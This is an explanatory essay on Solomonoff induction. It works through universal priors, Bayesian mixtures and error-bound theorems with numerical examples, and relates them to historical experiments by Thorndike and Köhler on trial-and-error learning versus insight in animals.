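# Solomonoff induction and whether trial-and-error optimisation counts as intelligence

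## What does Solomonoff induction have to do with trial and error?

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data, drops the programs whose output contradicts the data seen so far, and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out in full, but it serves as a standard because it describes what prediction would look like if computation had no limits.

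Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American mathematician, developed the method. He studied physics at the University of Chicago and attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's courses there. He took part in the 1956 Dartmouth College summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, and set out the method in a technical report in 1960. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a single starting probability to replace the many different ones that users of Bayes' rule otherwise have to supply.

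Trial and error means generating candidates, testing them and keeping those that do better. Solomonoff induction looks like an extreme case, since it tests every possible program. This raises the question of what an ideal search over programs shows about prediction. It also raises the question of whether trial and error is a form of intelligence or only a way of getting good answers without intelligence. The second question also applies to biological evolution and much of AI training. It bears on the debate over AI risk, where some writers define intelligence so broadly that such processes come close to qualifying.

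### From a bag of coins to a universal machine

A *hypothesis* is a claim about where observations come from. Suppose a bag holds nine fair coins and one with heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin without looking and starts tossing it. "This is the two-headed coin" is a hypothesis. Its *prior probability*, its probability before any toss, is one in ten.

*Bayes' rule* is the correct way to update a hypothesis's probability as evidence arrives. You multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose the prior is 0.1 for a two-headed coin and 0.9 for a fair one. Three heads in a row are certain with the two-headed coin and have a one in eight chance with the fair coin. The products are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to about 47 per cent. A fourth head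 would raise it to 64 per cent, and a tail at any point would reduce it to zero permanently.

The prior is easy to set in the coin example because somebody counted the coins in the bag. Usually there is no such count, and the choice of prior is subjective. Altair and Muehlhauser (2012), in *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, ask how the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 continues. If the rule is "list the odd numbers", the next number is 9. If the rule is 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), where n is the position in the sequence, the next number is 33. Both rules fit the first four numbers perfectly, so the data don't favour either one. Most people would bet on 9 because the first rule is simpler. Solomonoff's idea was to define "simpler" exactly, using the length of programs.

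A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, and any program can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. "Print 01 fifty times" is a short program that produces a hundred digits. If a hundred digits have no pattern, the shortest program that produces them may be about as long as one that lists every digit.

A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program, including programs that make it imitate other machines. Altair and Muehlhauser imagine giving one the input 1011000101010. The last six digits are the number 42 in binary, and the first seven make the universal machine behave like a machine that squares numbers, so it prints the square of 42. If the ending is changed to 101011, it squares 43 instead. The code is invented, but the mathematician Alan Turing proved the principle in the 1930s. So a list of all possible inputs to one universal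 machine is also a list of every hypothesis that a computer could express. Solomonoff induction gives each of them a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. If the program behind "33" is ten bits longer than the program behind "9", it starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

Gács and Vitányi recount an exchange at Dartmouth between Solomonoff and John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem could be stated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting how a sequence continues did not have that form. McCarthy then wondered whether, if a machine printed the start of the sequence and kept going, one would accept the rest as a reasonable extrapolation. The conversation got no further, but his suggestion already turns prediction into a search for programs that reproduce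 the known part of the sequence.

### Blind, cumulative and guided search

The set of all candidates is the *search space*. A combination lock with four wheels has a search space of 10,000 settings. There are more than a trillion programs exactly 40 bits long.

*Optimisation* means finding candidates that rank high by some standard when a random pick would almost certainly rank low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a car in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Putting its parts together at random would almost never produce anything as good as a wheeled cart, let alone a car. An optimising process makes such improbable results probable. Yudkowsky counts both human thought and natural selection as optimisation, though he says this description is approximate because neither people nor evolution pursue a consistent goal. Elsewhere, he ties intelligence to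 how efficiently a process optimises.

The number of tries a search needs depends greatly on how it chooses them. In the lock example, a thief who dials 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on is making a *blind search*, in which nothing learned along the way affects what comes next. This takes about 5,000 tries on average.

Now suppose the lock is worn, and each wheel clicks at its correct digit. The thief can set one wheel, leave it there and move to the next. The average falls to 22 tries and the maximum is 40. This is *cumulative selection*, in which partial successes survive and later trials build on them. The thief is no cleverer than before, and the gain comes entirely from the clicks. It disappears on a lock without them, where three correct digits feel the same as none.

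Natural selection is the main example of trial and error that builds on earlier results. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, but each generation starts from what survived the last one. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a cat's brain, which learns throughout the cat's life but loses everything it has learned when the cat dies. Humans can pass on what they learn through language and writing, so one person can start from a skill that another found by trial.

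A third thief knows the owner and tries the 366 possible birthdays first. This is *guided search*, in which a model of the problem or the record of past results decides what to try next. It can be very fast if the guide is right, but if the owner chose the digits at random, the thief has wasted 366 tries. In practice, guided search is hard to separate from cumulative selection, because a searcher who keeps what worked will often begin to favour similar things.

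### Trials in the world and trials in a model

Any of the three thieves could also search for the combination at home, using an exact computer simulation of the lock. Even the blind one could try all 10,000 settings in an instant, then walk up to the door and dial once.

A trial in the world takes time and may cause damage, and sometimes, as in evolution, a failed trial is a dead organism. A trial inside a model or a computation uses only computing resources, but its result is no more reliable than the model. Such trials are also hidden from onlookers. If a stranger used them to work out how to open an unfamiliar lock, someone watching the door would see it open at the first attempt and might call that brilliant.

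Solomonoff induction carries out all its trials within a computation. In Altair and Muehlhauser's description, one runs every program, keeps those whose output matches the recorded data and discards the rest. The method never acts on anything, so any conclusions it suggests about search and intelligence apply to search within a computation. Extending them to a creature that learns by acting in the world requires further argument.

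### Cats in boxes and apes with sticks

Psychologists were arguing about how trial and error relates to intelligence long before computers existed. Edward Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) reprinted experiments he had first published in 1898. According to Clark (2019), the experiments were meant to trace human mental faculties to their origins in other animals. Thorndike was also attacking anecdotal accounts whose writers assumed that a cat that opened a latched door had reasoned about the latch.

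Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes with food in sight outside. A simple act opened the door, such as clawing at a wire loop or turning a wooden button. Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything, for eight or ten minutes if necessary, until some movement happened to release them, and none examined the box. Then he put them back and timed them again. One kitten, number 12, took 160 seconds to get out of the simplest box the first time, then 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and about 7 seconds after 24 trials. Thorndike said that success had "stamped in" the useful impulse, while the useless ones faded.

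He held that the gradual slope of these times "shows the absence of reasoning". An animal that had understood the box should get out at once from then on, so its times should drop suddenly. He added that a sudden drop would not prove reasoning either, because a single success can be enough to make a very simple act a habit. His strongest evidence came from a box with a thumb latch. Five of eight cats escaped, and three of those learned the trick. The other two got out several times and then gave up trying, which would be hard to explain if they had understood the latch. In another box, he released cats whenever they licked or scratched themselves. They learned to do this too, though neither act had any intelligible connection with the door.

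The cats found their way out by trying actions in the world, and past results partly guided what they tried. Thorndike noticed that a cat with experience of one box clawed more and squeezed less in the next.

In *The Mentality of Apes*, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler (1925) objected that the boxes were unfair because the cats often could not see the whole mechanism and so could not reason about it. The objection is sound for some of the boxes, including one in which, by Thorndike's own description, the string ran outside. It is weaker for the button, which turned within reach at the top of the door. Köhler also pointed to a detail that Thorndike had reported but could not explain. A cat that had pressed a lever in vain would press it again, but a cat whose lick failed to open the door did not at once lick again. Perhaps the cats did grasp some difference between working a mechanism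 and performing an act with no mechanical link to the door.

Köhler's experiments, most of them from the first half of 1914, used nine chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife. He blocked the direct way to a piece of fruit, left an indirect way open and kept everything in view. His most famous subject, a male named Sultan, had two hollow bamboo rods, each too short to reach the fruit beyond the bars. Nautilus' *What Became of the Chimps Who Revolutionized Our Understanding of Animal Behavior* describes how Sultan stuck the rods together to get a banana, and attributes "insight" to the Tenerife chimps.

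Köhler's account is messier. Sultan failed for more than an hour. He dragged over a box, which didn't help, and used one rod to push the other along the ground until it touched the banana, but he couldn't pull the banana in. Köhler put a finger into the open end of a rod as a hint, to no effect, and then called off the experiment. Within about five minutes, the keeper saw that Sultan, while playing idly with the rods, happened to hold them end to end. Sultan slid the thinner rod into the thicker one, jumped up, ran to the bars and pulled in a banana. The next day he spent a few seconds on the old method before joining the rods again. Later he joined three rods. Once, when a rod had closed ends, he looked at it and dropped it without trying to join it.

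Köhler's criterion for insight was "a complete solution with reference to the whole lay-out of the field", meaning one smooth action that fits the situation from the start, often after a pause in which the animal looks around. He conceded the accident with the rods but thought it had only helped Sultan to an understanding that governed everything he did afterwards. Sultan's rejection of one rod supports this view, since an animal that merely repeated a rewarded movement would have tried to join it. But Köhler did not see the decisive five minutes himself, and he relied on observers to judge smoothness, whereas Thorndike timed his animals. Köhler also reported that the same apes, once they had the idea of putting one box on another, could make the pile stand only by muddling about.

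A smooth solution after a pause doesn't rule out trial and error either. Sultan may have been trying out actions in his head and discarding them, like the thief with the simulated lock, and an observer outside the bars would have seen the same behaviour. Köhler expressly offered no theory of what happened in the pause.

### Why the two questions meet

Solomonoff's admirers offer the outline of a theory in which intelligence could be a mechanical search. *Biography and Pictures*, a page on the website about Solomonoff's work, quotes him recalling that he wondered whether there was a general method by which scientists could discover all scientific truths. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends his method as a formal account of inductive reasoning, a problem that has occupied philosophers for thousands of years. Altair and Muehlhauser go further,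 saying that a computer running an algorithm for finding truth would be an artificial intelligence. They admit that checking every hypothesis seems "a little mindless and inefficient", and do not expect the first true AI to work that way.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) suggests that the theory of general AI may have begun with Solomonoff. Marcus Hutter then used Solomonoff's probabilities to define AIXI, an ideal agent that makes predictions and chooses actions, and Shane Legg turned AIXI into a measure of intelligence. Orseau and Ring add that none of this is a practical theory of AI, because it ignores real-world constraints.

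Critics reply, for different reasons, that search is not intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch holds that intelligence lies in creating explanations. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2018), in *When Does Rationality as Search Have Nontrivial Implications*, argues against the idea that good thinkers approximate the ideal search. Any method a real agent can use is one of the candidates over which the ideal searches, and the agent runs that one method and ignores the others. Saying that it approximates the ideal is like saying that a strong chess player approximates polling every possible player and trusting those with the best records most. The player may well choose the moves such a poll would favour, but does so without consulting anyone.

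That is a good argument against treating Solomonoff induction as a description of how a mind works. But it doesn't settle what the chess player is doing while looking at the board, and much of that may be trying out moves.

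## How does Solomonoff induction turn programs into predictions?

The ideal search that nostalgebraist compares to a poll of every chess player produces the probability that the next symbol in some data will be a 0 or a 1. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four ways to calculate it. He thought they were probably equivalent but could not prove it, and he presented few rigorous results. Later work built on the method that starts from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print the data. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, credits the mathematician Leonid Levin with the first exact definition.

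The method needs its data as a single string of 0s and 1s, but almost any data can be written this way. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue between a sceptic and an enthusiast, gives the example of a robot with a webcam. The robot's video feed forms one long string, so predicting what it will see at sunrise means predicting how that string continues.

### A machine fed with coin flips

In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff describes the machine as having three tapes. It reads the input tape and writes on the output tape in one direction only, so it can never take back a symbol it has printed. It can move both ways on the third tape, which it uses for working. If some input makes the machine print 0101, any longer input that starts the same way makes it print 0101 too, possibly followed by more symbols.

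Now flip a fair coin for every bit of input, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and never stop. Most inputs of this kind produce nothing of interest. But for any string x there is some chance that the output will begin with x, and that chance is M(x), the universal prior. To calculate it, add up the chances of all the programs that do the job. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so

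M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is *minimal* for x if the machine would no longer print x without the program's last bit. Counting only minimal programs prevents double counting. Suppose the 5-bit program 10110 prints x. Its weight is 1/32. The 6-bit inputs 101100 and 101101 also print x, because the machine prints x before it reaches the sixth bit. At 1/64 each, they add another 1/32, and the four 7-bit extensions add 1/32 again. All these inputs describe the same event, in which the first five flips come out 10110, so counting every length would count that event infinitely many times and make the sum infinite.

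When only minimal programs count, no program on the list is the beginning of another. A run of flips can therefore start with at most one of them, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If the whole list were 0, 10 and 110, the weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8. The remaining 1/8 is the probability that the flips start with 111.

Rathmanner and Hutter show that counting inputs also leads to the rule that each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose all 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs are equally likely. A 5-bit program begins 128 of them, since the other seven bits can be anything, while a 12-bit program matches only one. The 5-bit program therefore gets 128 times the weight.

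The prediction follows by division:

M(next symbol | data) = M(data followed by that symbol) / M(data).

The probability that the next bit is 0 is the probability that the coin flips produce the data followed by a 0, divided by the probability that they produce the data. This is Bayes' rule, with nothing left to estimate. Programs that contradict the data contribute to neither probability. The others keep their original weights, which the division rescales.

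### A worked example

Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two programs reproduce them, although a real machine has infinitely many. The first program, "repeat 01", is 5 bits long and predicts that the next bit is 0. The second, "print 01010101, then 1s", is 12 bits long and predicts 1. These lengths are only illustrative.

The first program has a weight of 2^(−5), or 128/4,096, and the second has a weight of 2^(−12), or 1/4,096. So M(01010101) is 129/4,096 and M(010101010) is 128/4,096. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 128/129, or about 0.992, and the probability that it is 1 is about 0.008.

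Some programs stop producing output. If we add an 11-bit program that prints 01010101 and stops, its weight of 2/4,096 counts towards M(01010101) because its output begins with the data, but it supports neither a 0 nor a 1 as the next symbol. The probability of a 0 is now 128/131, about 0.977, and the probability of a 1 is still about 0.008. The remaining 0.015 is the probability that no further symbol comes. A program that runs forever without printing anything more has the same effect.

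For this reason M need not be a full probability distribution. In a full distribution, the probabilities of x0 and x1 always add up to the probability of x. With M they can add up to less, which makes M a *semimeasure*. Solomonoff's own prediction rule divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x), which amounts to assuming that another symbol will arrive. In the example, this rule brings the forecast for 0 back to 0.992.

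Now suppose the ninth symbol is a 1. "Repeat 01" drops out at once. If the 12-bit program were the only other one with anything to predict, its share would leap from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, and the method would be certain of another 1. That certainty comes from the shortness of the list. Many more programs fit the nine symbols, and one of them might be a 13-bit program that means "repeat 010101011". Leaving the silent program aside, the shares look like this:

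| Program | Length | Share after 01010101 | Share after 010101011 | Tenth symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 98.8% | 0% | – |
| Print 01010101, then 1s | 12 bits | 0.8% | 66.7% | 1 |
| Repeat 010101011 | 13 bits | 0.4% | 33.3% | 0 |

The third program made almost no difference to the forecast before the surprise, but now supplies a third of it. Its weight has not changed, and its share grew only because the surprise ruled out a much heavier program.

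From the start, the sum in Solomonoff induction includes every hypothesis that a program can express, so the method never has to invent one. In the example, "repeat 010101011" was in the sum before the first symbol arrived, so the surprise did not start a search for a new hypothesis. This suggests a different description from the one in the Arbital dialogue, where the sceptic asks whether the method must be given its hypotheses or invents them from scratch, and the enthusiast says it invents them.

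The same feature settles how to treat a theory that someone thinks of only after seeing the evidence. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning has trouble here, since the new theory had no prior to update. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that the theory's length had already fixed its prior, and that the old evidence counts as if the theory had been under consideration from the start. A theory that merely lists the data gains no unfair advantage, because it is at least about as long as the data's shortest description and so starts with a tiny weight if the data are complex.

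### The shortest program and the others

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. It is low for 01 repeated fifty times and high for a hundred digits with no pattern. The measure is named after Andrey Kolmogorov, who wanted to define randomness and published the idea in 1965, but according to Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), the first version in print was in Solomonoff's 1964 work. Gács and Vitányi name Gregory Chaitin as a third inventor.

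The shortest program for x has the largest weight in M(x) and often contributes a large part of the total, so Solomonoff approximates the probability of x as 2^(−K(x)). This may be why people often mistakenly think that Solomonoff induction finds the shortest program that fits the data and predicts whatever that program prints next.

Someone who followed that procedure would have been certain of a 0 after 01010101. The ninth symbol would have ruled out their program, leaving them with no forecast until they found another. They would also sometimes predict the less probable symbol. Suppose the shortest program that fits some data has 10 bits and predicts 1, while twelve programs of 13 bits predict 0. Each of the twelve has an eighth of the shortest program's weight, so together they outweigh it by 12 to 8, and Solomonoff induction gives 0 a probability of 0.6.

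Searching for short programs is still a reasonable way to approximate the method, and Solomonoff recommended it. Any genuine regularity in the data makes a shorter program possible, so a machine's success at finding regularities can be measured by the length of the programs it finds. But there is no clear point at which to stop searching. Solomonoff pointed out that a long, fruitless search never proves that a sequence is random, because another ten minutes might turn up a pattern. No computer can calculate M itself.

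### Data with noise in them

A program that prints one fixed sequence looks like a poor hypothesis about a bent coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The natural hypothesis there is a probability. Solomonoff induction has a second form that uses such hypotheses directly. It is a *Bayesian mixture*, meaning a weighted average of the probabilities that different hypotheses give to the data:

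M(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x).

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) runs over the probability distributions that a program can compute, ν(x) is the probability that ν gives the string x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Strictly, ν also runs over distributions whose probabilities can add up to less than 1, as M's do.

Two of these hypotheses might be a fair coin with a 4-bit description and a bent coin, with a 70 per cent chance of heads, that takes 10 bits to describe. The bent coin's six extra bits make the fair coin 64 times as probable at the start. If ten tosses give seven heads, this result is about 2.3 times as probable with the bent coin, so the fair coin still leads by 28 to 1 and the forecast for heads is about 0.51. If a hundred tosses give seventy heads, the evidence favours the bent coin by about 3,700 to 1. This outweighs the penalty for its longer description, so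 the bent coin leads by almost 60 to 1 and the forecast is just under 0.70.

No single toss eliminates either hypothesis. A tail multiplies the bent coin's weight by 0.3, whereas the first tail reduced the weight of the two-headed coin in the bag to zero.

A sum over programs that each print one fixed output can agree with this because the bits on the input tape are coin flips. *Law without law* (2017) states that, in general, every distribution in the mixture is the output of some machine fed with random bits, and that a universal machine can imitate any such machine once it has read a description of it. For the bent coin, the imitated machine could read its input as the digits of a random number between 0 and 1, print a 1 for heads if the number is below 0.7 and a 0 otherwise, and start again with fresh digits.

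The first ten flips spell out the description of this machine with probability 2^(−10). If they do, the later flips supply the random digits, and the output begins with x with probability exactly ν(x). The programs that start with this description therefore contribute 2^(−10) × ν(x) to M(x), and this contribution is the bent coin's term in the mixture. Each of these programs is deterministic because its later bits contain the noise. For a long string x, nearly all of these programs are long and have tiny weights, but there are very many of them.

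Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two forms agree to within a constant factor, which a suitable choice of definitions removes. In the mixture form, M(x) is a sum with a term for every ν, so it can never be smaller than any one ν(x) by more than a fixed factor. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses this property to define "universal" in "universal semimeasure", and the bounds on the method's errors depend on it.

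If a program can compute what a brain does, the mixture also contains an exact copy of the reader, looking at the string and trying to guess what comes next (Yudkowsky, 2015). The copy starts with a very low weight because a person takes so many bits to describe. But if the reader is good at spotting the pattern, the copy's share grows at the expense of simpler predictors that miss it. In nostalgebraist's analogy of polling chess players, this is like including the strong player at the board in the poll.

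### Epicurus and Ockham

Expositions often present Solomonoff induction as a combination of two old principles. The first, traditionally credited to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, is to keep every theory consistent with the observations. One of his followers gave the example of a dead body seen from far away. The cause might be poison, disease or an attack, and until someone looks closer, you have to list every possible cause to be sure of including the true one. The second principle, associated with the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is to prefer the simplest theory that fits.

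Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every program that fits the data, as Epicurus advised, and more weight to shorter programs, as Ockham would. Rathmanner and Hutter use the example of a watch that shows one o'clock to explain why equal weights would be of little use. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has put the watch forward as a joke. If all such explanations deserved equal belief, the watch would be useless for telling the time. Solomonoff induction keeps the explanation about the friend but gives it less weight because it takes longer to specify.

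Programs can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and any fixed positive weight would add up to infinity. Since there are only finitely many programs of each length, any prior over all of them must give very little weight to each program beyond some length. This makes some preference for simplicity unavoidable, but only a weak one. The weight doesn't have to halve with each extra bit, and a prior could still give most of its weight to a single program a million bits long.

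Rathmanner and Hutter see the method as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, because the counting argument begins with equal weights for all inputs of a given length and ends with a preference for short programs. Solomonoff was more cautious. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, he said only that Occam's razor "suggested" that his definition might be valid.

Sterkenburg proved in a 2015 paper that any M that comes from a fair coin and one universal machine also comes from a biased coin and some other universal machine, which weakens the argument from counting. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten, and heads writes a 1. A program of twenty 1s then has probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which is greater than the 0.1 probability of the one-bit program 0. Yet the resulting probabilities for the data can be exactly the same as with the fair coin. Equal treatment of inputs and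 the penalty on length are therefore features of one description of M that other descriptions of the same M lack.

In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg also rejects the wider claim that the method justifies a preference for simplicity without assuming anything about the world. In his view, the preference is an assumption about what the data will be like. If someone doubts that simple patterns are likely to continue, the method can't settle that doubt without circularity, because the choice of weights assumes they are before any data have come in.

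## What has been proved about it, and on what assumptions?

The assumed weights may suit the data badly, but the main theorems about Solomonoff induction limit the harm this can do. When some program can compute the source of the data, the method's total error stays below a limit proportional to that program's length, even if the data never end. The proofs are short and all start from the same inequality.

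### Dominance

Let μ (the Greek letter mu) stand for the probability distribution that really produces the data, and suppose that the shortest program for it has K(μ) bits. Then for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

Mathematicians call this property *dominance*. It holds because M is a mixture, a weighted sum with no negative terms, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for μ, which is 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). For the bent coin with the 10-bit description, this means M gives any string of tosses, however long, at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the bent coin gives it.

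Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states the inequality for the coin-flip form of M, where the exponent contains an extra constant that depends on the machine but not on the data. This constant is why the limits below include the word "about".

### Data without noise

If the source is a K-bit program that prints one infinite sequence, then μ gives probability 1 to every prefix x of that sequence. By dominance, M(x) is therefore at least 2^(−K), however long x is.

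Suppose someone guesses each symbol by picking the one that M makes more probable. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so if the guess is wrong, the symbol that arrived had a probability of at most 1/2. M for the longer string is M for the shorter one multiplied by that probability, so every wrong guess at least halves M. Since M starts at 1 or less, it is at most 2^(−m) after m wrong guesses. But it can't fall below 2^(−K), so m can't exceed K. A 1,000-bit source therefore causes at most about 1,000 wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs.

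A confident mistake cuts the weight of the surviving programs by more than half. If the true rule among the three programs that fitted 01010101 is the 13-bit one, "repeat 010101011", the method guesses the ninth and tenth symbols wrongly. In units of 2^(−13), the surviving weight falls from 259 to 3 after the first mistake and to 1 after the second. That is about eight halvings for two mistakes, because nearly all the weight was on the wrong symbol the first time.

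In general, the limit cannot be lowered much. Hutter notes in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that some collections of hypotheses force a number of mistakes equal to the base-2 logarithm of the collection's size. For example, ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. If all the sets have equal weight, then whatever the method guesses, one set contradicts every guess, and the method makes ten mistakes if that set is the correct one.

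Rathmanner and Hutter report a related limit on the probability that M fails to give to the correct symbol at each step. Over all time, these shortfalls add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit source. Because the total is finite even over endless steps, the shortfalls must shrink towards zero, so the forecasts approach certainty in the correct symbol.

### Data with noise

No method can limit the number of wrong guesses about a fair coin, so for noisy sources the theorems compare the method's forecast with the true probability. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that

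expected total of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

Both probabilities are for the next symbol being a 1. The total runs over all steps, and "expected" means averaged over the sequences the source might produce. Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.347, the limit for a 1,000-bit source is about 347.

The proof goes through a different measure of error, the *relative entropy*. If the true probability of a 1 at some step is y and the forecast is z, the relative entropy at that step is

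h = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

The quantity h is the expected logarithm of the true probability of the symbol that arrives divided by its forecast probability. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so their logarithms add. The expected total of h over a string x is therefore the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)). By dominance, μ(x)/M(x) is never more than 2^(K(μ)), so this total is at most K(μ) × ln 2. For any true probability y and forecast probability z, 2(y − z)² is never greater than h. If y is 0.7 and z is 0.5, for example, 2(y − z)² is 0.080 and h is 0.082. The expected total of the squared errors is therefore at most half of K(μ) × ln 2.

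For the 10-bit bent coin, the limit is about 3.5. Each forecast of 0.5 for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time adds 0.04 to the total, so on average the forecast can stay at 0.5 for at most about 87 tosses. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the forecast was 0.51 after ten tosses and almost 0.70 after a hundred.

A finite total of squared errors doesn't rule out an endless supply of extra wrong guesses. Hutter gives the case of a forecaster who knows the source and errs at step n with probability 1/n², which adds up to fewer than two errors over all time. The method's own probability of error could be 1/n, which adds up to infinity, and the squared differences would still have a finite sum. His later theorems close this gap. Suppose that both the method and the informed forecaster always name the more probable symbol, and that the informed forecaster expects to make E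 errors. Then the method expects to make fewer than

H + √(4EH + H²)

errors beyond those, where H is at most about K(μ) × ln 2.

If a 1,000-bit source gives the likelier symbol a 70 per cent probability each time, the informed forecaster gets about 300,000 of the first million symbols wrong. The method gets at most about 29,500 more wrong, an excess of about 10 per cent. After a hundred million symbols, the excess is below 1 per cent.

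Hutter also works out when the method would start to make money in a dice game. One die has four black faces and two white ones, and the other has the reverse. A dealer chooses between them by a hidden rule. The player pays $3 a round and receives $5 for naming the right colour. Someone who knows the rule and always names the more likely colour gains 33 cents a round on average. A player who uses M to pick the more likely colour is in profit after at most about 229 rounds for each bit in the description of the game, or about 2,300 rounds for a 10-bit game.

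### What the limits count

All these theorems limit the method's errors, and therefore the data it needs, but none limits the computing it needs. A 1,000-bit program that takes a billion years to print each symbol counts the same as a fast program of that length, because no step of the proofs involves running time. There are about 10^301 programs of exactly 1,000 bits, but the limit on mistakes is only about 1,000 because a single observation can eliminate half of the total weight, however many programs share it.

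Like the thief with the simulated lock, Solomonoff induction can make unlimited trials inside its computation. The theorems count only the errors in its forecasts about the world, not these trials. They show that an unlimited search over programs would need very little data, but not that anyone could carry out such a search.

The limits also don't determine when the errors happen. A source might print zeros for a million steps and then start printing something complicated. For a sequence of 1s, Rathmanner and Hutter report that the probability M gives to a 0 at step n is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify n. A million takes fewer bits to specify than 982,093, so M gives a 0 a higher probability after a million 1s than after 982,093 of them, though both are tiny.

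They also give a limit on future errors, which depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the source to someone who already has the data. Suppose the data are a single image repeated forever, and the image has a complexity of a million bits. The limit starts on the order of a million errors. After the image has appeared once, "repeat that" is a complete description of the source, so only a few errors can remain.

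### The proof works for any mixture

The proofs do not depend on short programs having more weight. They require only that a true hypothesis has some positive weight w. The predictor then makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses if there is no noise, or has a total squared error of at most ½ ln(1/w) if there is. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, points out that Solomonoff's proof covers every Bayesian mixture over a list of hypotheses, and Hutter states his theorems in this general form. For example, an engineer with 1,024 equally weighted ideas about what makes a warning light flash will make at most ten wrong guesses if one of the ideas is exactly right.

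The engineer has no guarantee if all 1,024 ideas are wrong. Solomonoff's mixture is distinctive because its list includes every source that a program can compute. This is possible because programs can be put in a numbered list, so each can have a positive weight without the total exceeding 1. The real numbers between 0 and 1 can't be listed this way, so no prior can give positive weight to every possible bias of a coin.

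### Is the source computable?

Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption. In their view, every scientific model consists of precise rules that a program could follow, and a program supplied with random bits can also model quantum physics. Sterkenburg (2026), in the survey chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that it is hard to evaluate the claim that nature produces only computable data. He cites the statistician Schervish's remark that, as far as he knew, nature was not restricted to what statisticians can compute.

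One version of the theorem avoids the assumption. It measures a forecaster's loss at each step as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the symbol that arrived. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1 gives no loss. On any sequence, M's total loss exceeds that of any computable forecaster by at most the length of that forecaster's program. Sterkenburg's chapter proves the general form for mixtures, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the result for Solomonoff's prior. The proof again needs only dominance, because M's total loss on a string x is log₂(1/M(x)).

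If a 1,000-bit program forecasts an incomputable source well, M does almost as well, and its total log loss is never more than about 1,000 bits above the program's. If no program forecasts the source well, M may fail too.

This guarantee covers the total charge, so M may satisfy it and still make errors on the symbols that matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences such as 001100001100, in which every second bit copies the one before it and the other bits may follow no computable rule. Earlier work had shown that M's errors on the copied bits shrink to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the sum of these errors can still be infinite, though it grows slowly. M can satisfy the guarantee even then, because it may gain as much on the other bits as it loses on the copies. If you raise each error to a power greater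 than 1 before adding, the sum is finite, but the upper bound they prove on it more than doubles with each extra bit in the pattern's program. The sequences with an infinite sum are all incomputable, and every computable source has probability zero of producing one.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov's second result concerns classification, which is closer to how people use learning machines. They imagine a learner that receives video files and must say whether each is in colour. The rule may be short, but a realistic distribution over films would be very complex, and Solomonoff's limit on errors depends on the complexity of both together. For rules that a program can apply within a fixed time, they prove a limit that depends on the rule alone and grows only polynomially with its length, however the films arise. This limit is again on the sum of errors raised to a power greater than 1. They add that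 a version of M that takes the films as given and predicts only the labels keeps even the plain sum of errors finite.

### Does the predictor only watch?

All these proofs assume that the method's predictions do not affect the data it receives. What Thorndike's cats observed, however, depended on what they clawed. A cat that never touched the wooden button would get no data about it, and could accurately predict everything it did observe without learning what the button does.

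Errors can also matter more when an agent has to act. A thousand wrong forecasts over an endless future are few if nothing depends on them, but a single wrong action could kill the agent.

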